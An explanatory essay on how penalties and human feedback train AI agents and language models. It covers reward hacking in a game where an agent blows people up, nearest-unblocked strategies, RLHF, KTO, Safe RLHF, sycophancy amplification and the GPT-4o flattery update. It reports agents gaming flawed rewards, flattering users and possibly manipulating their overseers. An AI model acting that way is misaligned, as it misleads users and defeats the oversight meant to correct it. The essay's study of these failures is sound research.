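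Some of the agent's remaining success in the game CoinRun was probably accidental. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few examples in which the coin is not at the end of the level can therefore make a large difference.

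Examples like these may be harder to get for a penalty than for a reward. A CoinRun agent produces new evidence about its goal as it looks for it, but a robot that has learned to avoid the flowerbed rarely produces new evidence about flowerbeds. The owner also has to guess which features the robot might be confusing. For example, the owner would have to suspect that the robot had learned to avoid soil before thinking to test it with seedlings on the patio.

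### A frown that the agent learned to seek

Armstrong thinks most failures to make AI do what people want are failures to extend human values to new situations, and he built a small game called Humans to study one such failure. People fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past blocks and off the right side before they die. One key makes the person in front drill through the next block. Another makes that person explode, which clears nearby blocks but kills the person and anyone close by.

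Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen. Each explosion brings up a large yellow frowny face to remind human players that they have made a mistake. The game doesn't subtract points when the face appears, and the agent started with no examples of explosions labelled as bad.

The agent had to learn what counts as success from recordings of a person playing well. A reward model learned to recognise when the score went up by training on the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue. It made almost no mistakes on recordings it hadn't trained on. But each time the score went up, a rescued person left the screen and the yellow bar grew, and tests with edited images showed that the model had mostly learned to detect the change in the bar. It responded more often when the bar grew without a rescue than when a rescue happened and the bar didn't grow.

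When someone exploded, the frowny face spread a large patch of yellow over the bar. The reward model scored this higher than a real rescue. An agent trained to maximise that score learned to press the explosion key repeatedly and blew everyone up.

The face failed because a sign of disapproval means nothing to an agent until training connects it with something bad, and here training had connected yellow at the top of the screen with success. The game is therefore not an example of a penalty backfiring. If the program had subtracted enough points for each explosion, the agent would have had a reason to avoid them.

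### A repair that fixed the behaviour

The program then corrected itself without more help from a person. It collected the images that had scored highest during the agent's play and compared them with the highest-scoring images from the human recordings. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart almost immediately, sooner than it learned to tell the first ten levels from the next ten. Such a large difference is a warning that the agent may be exploiting an error, but it isn't proof, because the agent could have found a better way to rescue people.

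The program added the agent's images to the training examples with a low score, on the assumption that they were bad, and trained a second reward model. It could instead have shown both groups of images to a person and asked whether both deserved a high score. An agent trained on the second model pressed the drill key constantly, which is close to the best strategy. Its high-scoring images were also hard to distinguish from the human player's.

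This left the program with two reward models and no certainty about which was right. Two cautious methods used the lower of the models' scores, either for each state or for each whole game, and both saved nearly everyone. Averaging the two models worked less well, and giving the original model twice the weight in the average was disastrous.

A reader who copied the game's code then tested the second model on edited images in which the bar grew but nobody escaped. Its average response was 0.597, compared with 0.578 for the original model. Both models' responses were close to 0 when somebody escaped and the bar stayed still. The results were similar for every number of relabelled images the reader tried, up to 720. The explosions had stopped, but the reward model was still responding to the bar rather than to the escapes.

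The reader explains this by pointing out that all the relabelled images came from real play, where a rescue always makes the bar grow. A model can learn from such images that frowny faces are bad, but not that a rescue counts even without the bar. To test this, the reader edited images of rescues so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as high-scoring. Even 40 of these images raised the response to a rescue without the bar above 0. The response to the bar alone also fell, from 0.516 to 0.191, although the reader had never labelled an image of the bar alone as bad.

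This was one small, informal test on a simple game. The positive examples were edited, while the negative ones came from real play, so the improvement may have come from the editing, which separated the rescue from the bar, and not from the positive labels. An edited image of the bar growing without a rescue, labelled as low-scoring, would also separate them, but through disapproval. If that works equally well, the tulip owner doesn't have to switch to praise and could instead object to a recording of crushed seedlings on the patio, where there is plant damage but no soil.

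### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent can also do new harm even when it understands a penalty perfectly. The penalty covers only the actions that the designer described, and the agent still gets task reward for whatever made those actions attractive. Its best remaining option is often an action similar to the penalised ones. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Suppose the robot can drive over the tulips for a return of 10, over the lettuces beside them for 9, over the seedling trays for 8, or along the path for 7. If the owner sets a large penalty for crushing tulips, the robot drives over the lettuces. If the owner adds another for crushing lettuces, it drives over the seedlings. It takes the path only after a third penalty. When each penalty covers one kind of damage, the owner needs one for every harmful route with a higher return than the best harmless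 route, and may discover each one only after the robot has used it.

In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a designer can check every square to confirm that no permitted move has the same effect as the forbidden one. But nobody can list all the ways to damage a garden, so any list of forbidden actions leaves gaps that an agent can exploit. Similarly, when a law bans a profitable practice, some businesses switch to the closest one that the wording doesn't cover.

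*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an online post, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid blue vases, then red ones, and so on. A comment under the post gives a real example from a naval wargame, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko several times found a similar strategy after the rules changed.

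The post suggests that a robot should work out what its prohibitions have in common. If it is told not to break several particular vases, it could infer that it shouldn't break any vase. From a more varied list, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, it might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. But it might instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the prohibitions. The author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

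Some readers thought the vase example exaggerated the problem. One pointed out that a boy whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. That is a fair point about children, who already know a good deal about breaking things and how adults react to it. The Pong agent started with no such knowledge, but large language models start with much more, so experiments on how far their training carries over to new harms are a better test of this objection.

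Another reader argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so the easiest rule to learn might be the one the designer wanted. A third replied that this fails whenever the unwanted rule is simpler. For example, if a person rewards the agent by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule that fits.

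Each argument seems right about a different kind of mistake. A preference for simple rules should help an agent ignore incidental details, such as the colour of a vase. But it doesn't help when something simple accompanies every case of harm or success, as the yellow bar accompanied every rescue.

### Treating the reward as evidence of what the designer wants

A designer can't list every harm, but a robot could be careful in surroundings its designer didn't have in mind when writing its instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on a map without lava and doesn't think to mention lava. An ordinary robot would take her reward literally and might later drive straight through lava. With the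 method, the robot instead treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the map she wrote it for.

The reward for a trip is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote down and w\* for the weights that would express what she really wants. φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows w̃ on the training map, and w\*·φ̃ multiplies each count by its true weight and adds up the results. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The formula means that she is likely to write a reward that produces behaviour she likes on the training map. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, adds that she knows the true reward only implicitly.

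The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible w\* from w̃. The training map has no lava, so the count for lava in φ̃ is 0, and a true lava weight of −100 gives the same result as a true weight of 0. The robot learns a lot about dirt and grass from Alice's reward, but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The robot also needs a cautious way of planning. Suppose it treats lava weights of −5, 0 and +5 as equally likely. A direct route crosses one square of lava and is otherwise worth 9, while a detour is worth 7. The direct route could be worth 4, 9 or 14, which averages 9, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot compare worst cases instead. The worst case is 4 for the direct route and 7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The Humans program was cautious in the same way when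 it used the lower of its two scores.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan like this, including taking the worst case for each state or for a whole trip. In a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, judging each state separately worked better. The robot then needed only one plausible reward function that made lava bad, whereas judging the whole trip required a single reward function that captured the worst case for every terrain at once.

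The tests used simulated maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that treated its reward as evidence of what Alice wanted drove into lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and each square gave it only a list of 50 sensor values. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The first robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to work out Alice's wishes, and how uncertain to be about them, from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw sensor values.

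Another Lavaland test resembles the problem with the yellow bar. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on the test map one sensor registered some lava squares as the target and the other registered them as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified, because Alice's reward didn't indicate which sensor to trust.

If the tulip owner had written a penalty before the garden had any seedlings, a robot using this method would steer around the new seedling trays. It would pass the same-harm test, but only because the trays were unfamiliar, and it might be just as careful with a new doormat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect robots to need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also requires a lot of computation, and it works only if a weighted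 sum of the robot's features can come close to what the designer wants.

The assumption that the designer would have noticed bad behaviour during training is a more serious weakness for preventing harm. Suppose the seedlings had been on the patio from the start, the owner's reward had sent the robot over them, and the owner had not noticed. For an owner who cares about seedlings, w\*·φ̃ would be low, so the formula would assign such an owner a lower probability. The robot would treat the owner's failure to notice as evidence that crushing seedlings is fine.

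## How does human disapproval reach a language model?

A language model acts by writing, so people who disapprove of its actions have to object to its answers. Suppose the tulip owner asks a chatbot how to keep a neighbour's cat off the flowerbed, and one answer recommends putting out poisoned food. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make the chatbot give that answer less often, but in the standard procedure a person records only that another answer was better, not that this one was harmful.

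### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that can already answer questions and have it write several answers to the same prompt.
2. People compare the answers and record which ones they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. The developers train the language model to write answers with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

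The reward model usually relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The formula predicts an even split among raters when the scores are equal, 73% preferring A when r(A) is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

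In the last step, the developers look for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where y is an answer and π₀ is the original model. The second term lowers the reward for an answer that has become more likely than it used to be, and β sets how strongly. Without it, the policy could drift into ungrammatical text that happens to score well. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), so a smaller β lets the scores change the model more.

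In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips of one or two seconds and judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They taught one robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave up to 36 comparisons per ranking. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

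Rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passed software test, are now the standard, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). Training can continue much longer on such rewards before the policy starts to exploit errors in them. For tasks that no program can check, developers often have a language model score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward then depends heavily on how good that judge is, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. Reward models trained on comparisons remain useful for open-ended tasks, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that they can be opaque. Developers also combine these sources, so a person's disapproval may be only one of several signals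 that affect an answer's reward.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers to the question about the cat. Most raters prefer the wire snare to the poison, and the chicken wire to both, so the reward model scores the poison 0, the wire snare 2 and the chicken wire 3. The table shows how often the chatbot gives each answer before and after training, with β set to 1.

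| Answer | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put out poisoned food | 0 | 60% | 14% |
| Set a wire snare | 2 | 35% | 62% |
| Lay chicken wire over the soil | 3 | 5% | 24% |

Training has made the snare almost twice as common, even though a snare would injure the cat and most raters preferred the chicken wire. A small enough β would make the chicken wire the usual answer. But if the model had never suggested chicken wire, the raters would have had only two harmful answers to compare, and training would have favoured the snare at any β.

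The scores don't show this problem. If the reward model scored the answers −10, −8 and −7 instead, the differences would be the same, so it would predict the same choices, and training would produce the same policy. The amount added or subtracted can even vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2 may belong to a harmful answer to one question and a harmless answer to another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that example answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

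Raters may have no way to object to both answers. In the 2017 experiments, they could mark two clips as equally good, which the program recorded as a tie, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the program discarded the comparison. Adding a refusal to the answers would help, because raters could rank it above both the poison and the snare. Whether they would do so depends on their instructions. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left for later work the question of when the model should refuse.

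Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common newer training method, has a similar limitation. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the answers above average more likely. If a group contains only the poison and the snare, with rewards of 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the snare gets +1. A fixed penalty for harming animals wouldn't change this, because it would lower both rewards and the average by the same amount.

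### Labels that apply to a single answer

Some methods let people reject an answer without choosing a better one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained models on answers that each carried one label, desirable or undesirable. Their method measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, as r = log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. For an undesirable answer, it minimises

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

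where λ_U is the weight given to disapproval and z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the original model overall. With λ_U and β at 1 and z₀ at 0, the loss for the poison answer starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.09 once the answer is ten times rarer, and to 0.01 once it is a hundred times rarer. The owner's thumbs-down can therefore lower the answer's probability even if nobody has written a better one.

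In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers had discarded 90% of its desirable examples. But the researchers derived most of the labels from comparisons, labelling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable, so the snare would be labelled desirable whenever it was compared with the poison. The results show that models can learn from single labels, but not whether people's objections to harmful answers would stop a model from giving them.

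KTO also gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with what the policy has learned. This limits the effect of mistaken clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. If training had made the poison answer far more likely, a valid thumbs-down might have little effect.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores harm separately from helpfulness. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learned a helpfulness score, R, and another learned a cost, C, from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model predicts that raters will label an answer harmful with probability σ(C), so zero is the boundary between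 safe and harmful. If C is 3 for the poison, 1 for the snare and −2 for the chicken wire, the predicted probabilities are 95%, 73% and 12%. Adding 10 to each C would make the model predict that all three answers are harmful.

The policy learns from R − λC, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight, λ. The program raises λ when the average cost is above a set limit and lowers it when the average is below, so the designers don't have to guess how large the penalty should be. They also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the adjustable one. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they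 gave one overall preference.

This is good evidence that separate harm labels can reduce harmful answers, although between rounds the researchers also added prompts that had exposed the model's weaknesses. The method limits only the average harm score. Nine answers at −1 and one at 3 average −0.6, which would satisfy a limit of zero even though one answer in ten recommends poison. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every answer, but found it difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning.

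Written rules can replace many individual labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that uses a short list of principles and no human labels for harm. A language model applies the principles and supplies the preferences that people would otherwise give. The paper presents this as a way to make the rules behind a model's behaviour easier to inspect and quicker to change. Even if a principle is absolute, such as "don't recommend hurting animals", a comparison between a response that recommends poison and one that recommends a snare still ranks one above the other.

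*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a method that keeps more of the rule in the reward. In a simplified example where the model should refuse a request, a short apology with a statement that it can't help gets 7 out of 7. Each fault, such as judgemental language, loses a point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content, such as a recipe for poison, gets 1, the lowest score. A refusal with two faults therefore gets 5, which is still higher than the score for a polite one that includes the recipe. The developers then combine this safety score with the score from a reward model for helpfulness, and the safety score has to outweigh any extra helpfulness reward the harmful answer gets.

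### Harm that raters miss and agreement that they reward

All these methods depend on somebody recognising the harm. Suppose the chatbot recommends covering the flowerbed with cocoa mulch, which can poison dogs. A rater who doesn't know this may prefer that answer because it is clearer than the alternative, and the reward model will learn to favour it. For a time, Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters whether answers were "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They asked about visible features instead, such as violent content. Their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even on which answer they preferred overall.

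Raters can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training amplifies a modest preference of this kind. Suppose a user holds a false belief, the original model agrees with it 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer agreement to correction. The reward model reproduces this preference if it scores agreement higher than correction by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training with β at 1 then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time, even though only 60% of raters prefer agreement.

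More generally, light training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. To see how often they do, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on these questions and less on the others.

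They also proposed a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 30% of the time. They didn't test this penalty themselves, and it requires a reliable detector. A policy might learn to endorse the mistake indirectly, through what it mentions.

Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this either, but a thumbs-down button does let users rate answers to their own prompts. A user who believes something false can click it because the chatbot corrected them.

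Such clicks were part of the reward used to train OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025. OpenAI believes that the update's changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. Users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so if those clicks favoured flattery in training, they probably favoured it in the trials too.

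*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can solve this. In its account, a rater who has to pick the better answer must reduce many considerations to one choice, and agreement is an easy cue that still influences that choice. It recommends instead training a model on what it must not do. The measurements by Shapira and colleagues don't support a claim that strong, since the reward models favoured correction on most questions. Negative labels can also have the same bias, as in the case of the user who dislikes being corrected.

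### A list of penalties that grows during training

A reward model's errors may become visible only once an agent has learned to exploit them. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes how this happened in the 2017 experiments when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent then reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model sometimes overestimated their value. One agent learned to hit a ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

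Baldo and colleagues published a method in October 2026, called Dynalize, that looks for such errors during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

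The program removes a penalty once none of the answers it checks in a training step shows that habit.

The researchers trained a model to reply as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. They compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone, and other language models graded the results on independent tests. The table shows the best grade during training and the grade after 200 steps.

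| Task and training method | Best grade | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6), reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (1–6), Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0–100), reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (0–100), Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the grades fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic". Dynalize reduced such patterns but didn't remove them all. It still got higher grades in counselling when two other language models graded the same conversations.

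Over the whole of training, the list grew to 20 different penalties in counselling and 15 in story writing. To test whether a better reward model would end the problem, Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 more comparisons, in which replies with the counselling habits lost to good ones. Its accuracy on test data barely changed (78.6%, compared with 78.5%). A policy trained with the new reward model still improved and then got worse, and most of the habits it developed were new.

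This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons will overrate some kinds of answer, and training moves the policy towards those that score highest. A penalty works best before a habit has spread to nearly every answer, because the training method compares each answer with 15 others to the same prompt. If all 16 begin with "Okay", a 0.5 penalty for that opening lowers all their scores equally and has no effect.

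Most of these habits were matters of style, and a single reply that starts with "Okay" does no harm. Rare and serious harms would be harder to catch, because over 200 steps the large model reads only about 1,280 of some 102,000 answers. It can also propose a penalty only for a habit that appears in answers to at least two different prompts. If the policy recommended poison once in 10,000 answers, the large model would probably never read one of those answers.

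## What does a penalty change inside a language model?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in an answer it gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When training penalises an answer, it changes the network so that these scores come out differently next time. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out the change for a single word. If the penalised word y had probability π_y and some other word v had probability π_v, then

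change in the score of y = −η × π_y × (1 − π_y)
change in the score of v = +η × π_v × π_y

where η sets the size of the step. The penalised word's score falls, and every other word's score rises in proportion to how likely that word already was.

Suppose the tulip owner's chatbot has written "To keep the cat off the flowerbed, put down", and only four words can follow. The table shows what happens when training penalises "poison" twice and then "snares" once. The step size is η = 4, much larger than in real training.

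| Next word | Before | One penalty for "poison" | Two penalties for "poison" | Then one for "snares" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 50% | 19% | 8% | 13% |
| snares | 30% | 55% | 68% | 37% |
| netting | 15% | 20% | 19% | 43% |
| pebbles | 5% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

After the first penalty, most of the probability that "poison" loses goes to "snares", another method that would hurt the cat. If the other three words had divided it in proportion to their earlier probabilities, "snares" would have reached 49% instead of 55%. The second penalty makes both harmless words slightly less likely. Only the penalty for "snares" makes "netting" the most likely word, and it also makes "poison" somewhat more likely again.

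A word with a near-zero probability gains almost nothing from the penalty. If "netting" had started at one in a million, its score would have risen only 1/300,000 as much as that of "snares". The factor 1 − π_y also makes strong habits hard to shift. A penalty for a word with a probability of 99% lowers its score about 1/25 as much as a penalty for a word at 50%. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since wrong answers also contain ordinary grammar that training shouldn't erase. But it also means that the first penalties for a harmful habit have the least effect when that habit is strongest.

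### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a language model can learn from penalties alone, which don't identify the right word. They used 7,500 mathematics problems. A model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. One version of the model learned only from the wrong answers, with a penalty for each, and another learned only from the right ones. Two more versions learned from both, one using GRPO and the other using PPO, an older standard method. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test problems from the same collection, MATH. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts was right.

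| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Models trained with penalties alone scored within a percentage point of those trained with the standard methods on a single attempt, and the penalties didn't narrow the range of problems the model could eventually solve. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, the single-attempt score was 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO.

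According to Zhu and colleagues, penalties refine what a model already knows. Qwen3-4B, for example, has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and in that mode it solved 94.5% of the problems without this training. The researchers trained and tested it with that mode switched off. The penalties therefore seem to have brought out an ability the model already had, by making its worse ways of answering less likely.

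The effect of penalty-only training depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning. Performance fell when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates, but adding rewards for right answers at a tenth of the penalties' strength prevented the decline. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried penalty-only training on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A mathematics model improved, though less than with both rewards and penalties. A model that had already learned to reason by copying a stronger one got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely words until irrelevant ones appeared.

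Penalties may also work differently when training includes rewards. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the penalties at each stage of training moved a model towards the answers it gave once training was finished. The penalties did so in penalty-only training, but in PPO and GRPO they mostly offset the effect of the rewards. This may keep a model trying alternatives, but it doesn't steer the model to any particular one. So the view that penalties guide a model to its next-best idea comes mainly from a kind of training that few developers use on its own.

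### From mathematics to conduct

If penalties work by choosing among things a model can already do, disapproval should be able to select a concept of harm that the model learned in pretraining, its first training on huge amounts of text, but not supply a missing one. When a person objects to the poison, a chatbot that has read thousands of stories about injured pets could connect the objection to harm and drop snares too. It would have no reason to drop them if it had never connected snares with injury.

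This inference extends results about mathematics to conduct, and no experiment described so far tests it directly. The nearest test is again about skills. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on two tasks. One was a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where the model was better at checking an answer than at finding one. Reinforcement learning taught it to make more attempts and check each of them, and penalties for failed attempts drove much of this change. The other task was long multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work. Letting the trained model write 16 times as much on this task raised its accuracy by 2% at most. Larger gains appeared only after the researchers first showed the model worked examples that included checks. The training used both rewards and penalties, which together did little to create the missing skill.

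Some evidence suggests that concepts of harm also depend on pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained copies of a small model on the same clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum full of abuse. With more 4chan text, the model wrote more abuse, but it also developed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which a simple classifier could read more accurately. When the researchers then adjusted the copies' internal activity to reduce toxicity, those trained on some 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained on none. This fits the idea that later training needs an existing concept to build on. But Li and colleagues got their result by adjusting activity directly and by giving written instructions, and penalties might not use the concept as well.

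The inference could be wrong in either direction. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for penalties, because the program that marks an answer wrong has the right answer to compare it with. A person who objects to the poison may have no particular alternative in mind. But "cannot supply" may be too strong. The formula describes one update to one set of scores, while thousands of penalties also change the network's internal features, and some of those features could be new. Tang and colleagues found that, compared with reward-only training, penalty-only training led the model to produce more word sequences it had not written before. New sequences of familiar words are weak evidence of a new concept, but they show that penalties can lead a model away from its usual answers.

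### When a penalty holds down good answers

A penalty for a bad answer can also make good answers less likely. Researchers first noticed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which depends only on how likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the training still counts as a success. Researchers call this fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to overlap between the two answers' effects on the network, which can make both probabilities rise or fall together.

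GRPO has a milder version of this effect. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) updated a model once on a single question, measured how much more likely the right answers became, and reset the model before the next question. For many questions the right answers became barely more likely, and for some they became less likely. Without the penalties, the gains were often several times larger.

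This happens because wrong answers contain a lot of correct material. One question asked how many odd primes are smaller than 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, left out 29 in a later step and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every word of that answer equally, including the correct list, which right answers also depend on.

Dropping the penalties altogether lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.3 points. Deng and colleagues instead estimated, for each word of a wrong answer, how much penalizing it would hold down the probability of the right answers from the same group. The estimate compares the network's internal states and prediction errors at that word with those in the right answers. They then reduced the penalty for the words with the highest estimates. In models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points over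 ordinary GRPO.

The same could plausibly happen with harmful advice. A penalty spread evenly over the answer the owner objected to might also make the warning "Never put down poison, because it could kill the cat" rarer, because the two share several words. The remedy would help only if the group also contained a good answer for comparison. If every answer recommended poison or snares, there would be no basis for choosing which words to penalize less.

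### Are prohibitions easier to teach than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments, Quan Cheng uses the success of penalty-only training to argue that prohibitions are a better foundation for AI safety than preferences. Cheng holds that errors and violations, unlike preferences, are discrete (each applies or doesn't), independent of one another, checkable, and stable across contexts. In Cheng's account, each new prohibition rules out some answers without allowing any that were already forbidden, so after enough prohibitions, nearly all the remaining answers should be acceptable.

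The premise fits some cases well. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false no matter who asks, and a program can check whether an answer contains somebody's card number. The premise also fits the mathematics experiments, where an answer is either right or wrong.

Harm fits it less well, mainly because harm depends on context. The sentence "antifreeze is deadly to cats" is a useful warning to most owners, but it could help someone who wants to kill the neighbour's cat. Reading out a patient's test results helps the patient, but violates their privacy if the listener is their employer. Harm is also hard to check. The raters in the Safe RLHF experiments agreed about safety no more often than about helpfulness.

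Prohibitions can also conflict. An owner whose cat has just eaten rat poison needs to know which doses are dangerous, and a chatbot with a rule against discussing lethal doses would have to break the rule or leave the cat at risk. Cheng says that prohibitions don't conflict, which is true if they only forbid certain content, because a refusal then satisfies all of them. But a chatbot that refuses everything doesn't help the owner. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone need positive teaching, and proposes prohibitions only for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. The cat's poisoning is a safety case, though, and refusing to answer leaves the cat at risk.

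Each prohibition logically narrows the set of allowed answers, but that doesn't establish how many prohibitions are enough. When Baldo and colleagues added penalties to a list during training, new bad habits kept appearing. In the cat example, forbidding poison leaves a smaller set of answers, of which snares are the most likely. Prohibitions look most useful where someone can list the violations and a program can detect them, which covers some serious harms but probably not most of the ways a chatbot can give bad advice.

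### Removed or suppressed?

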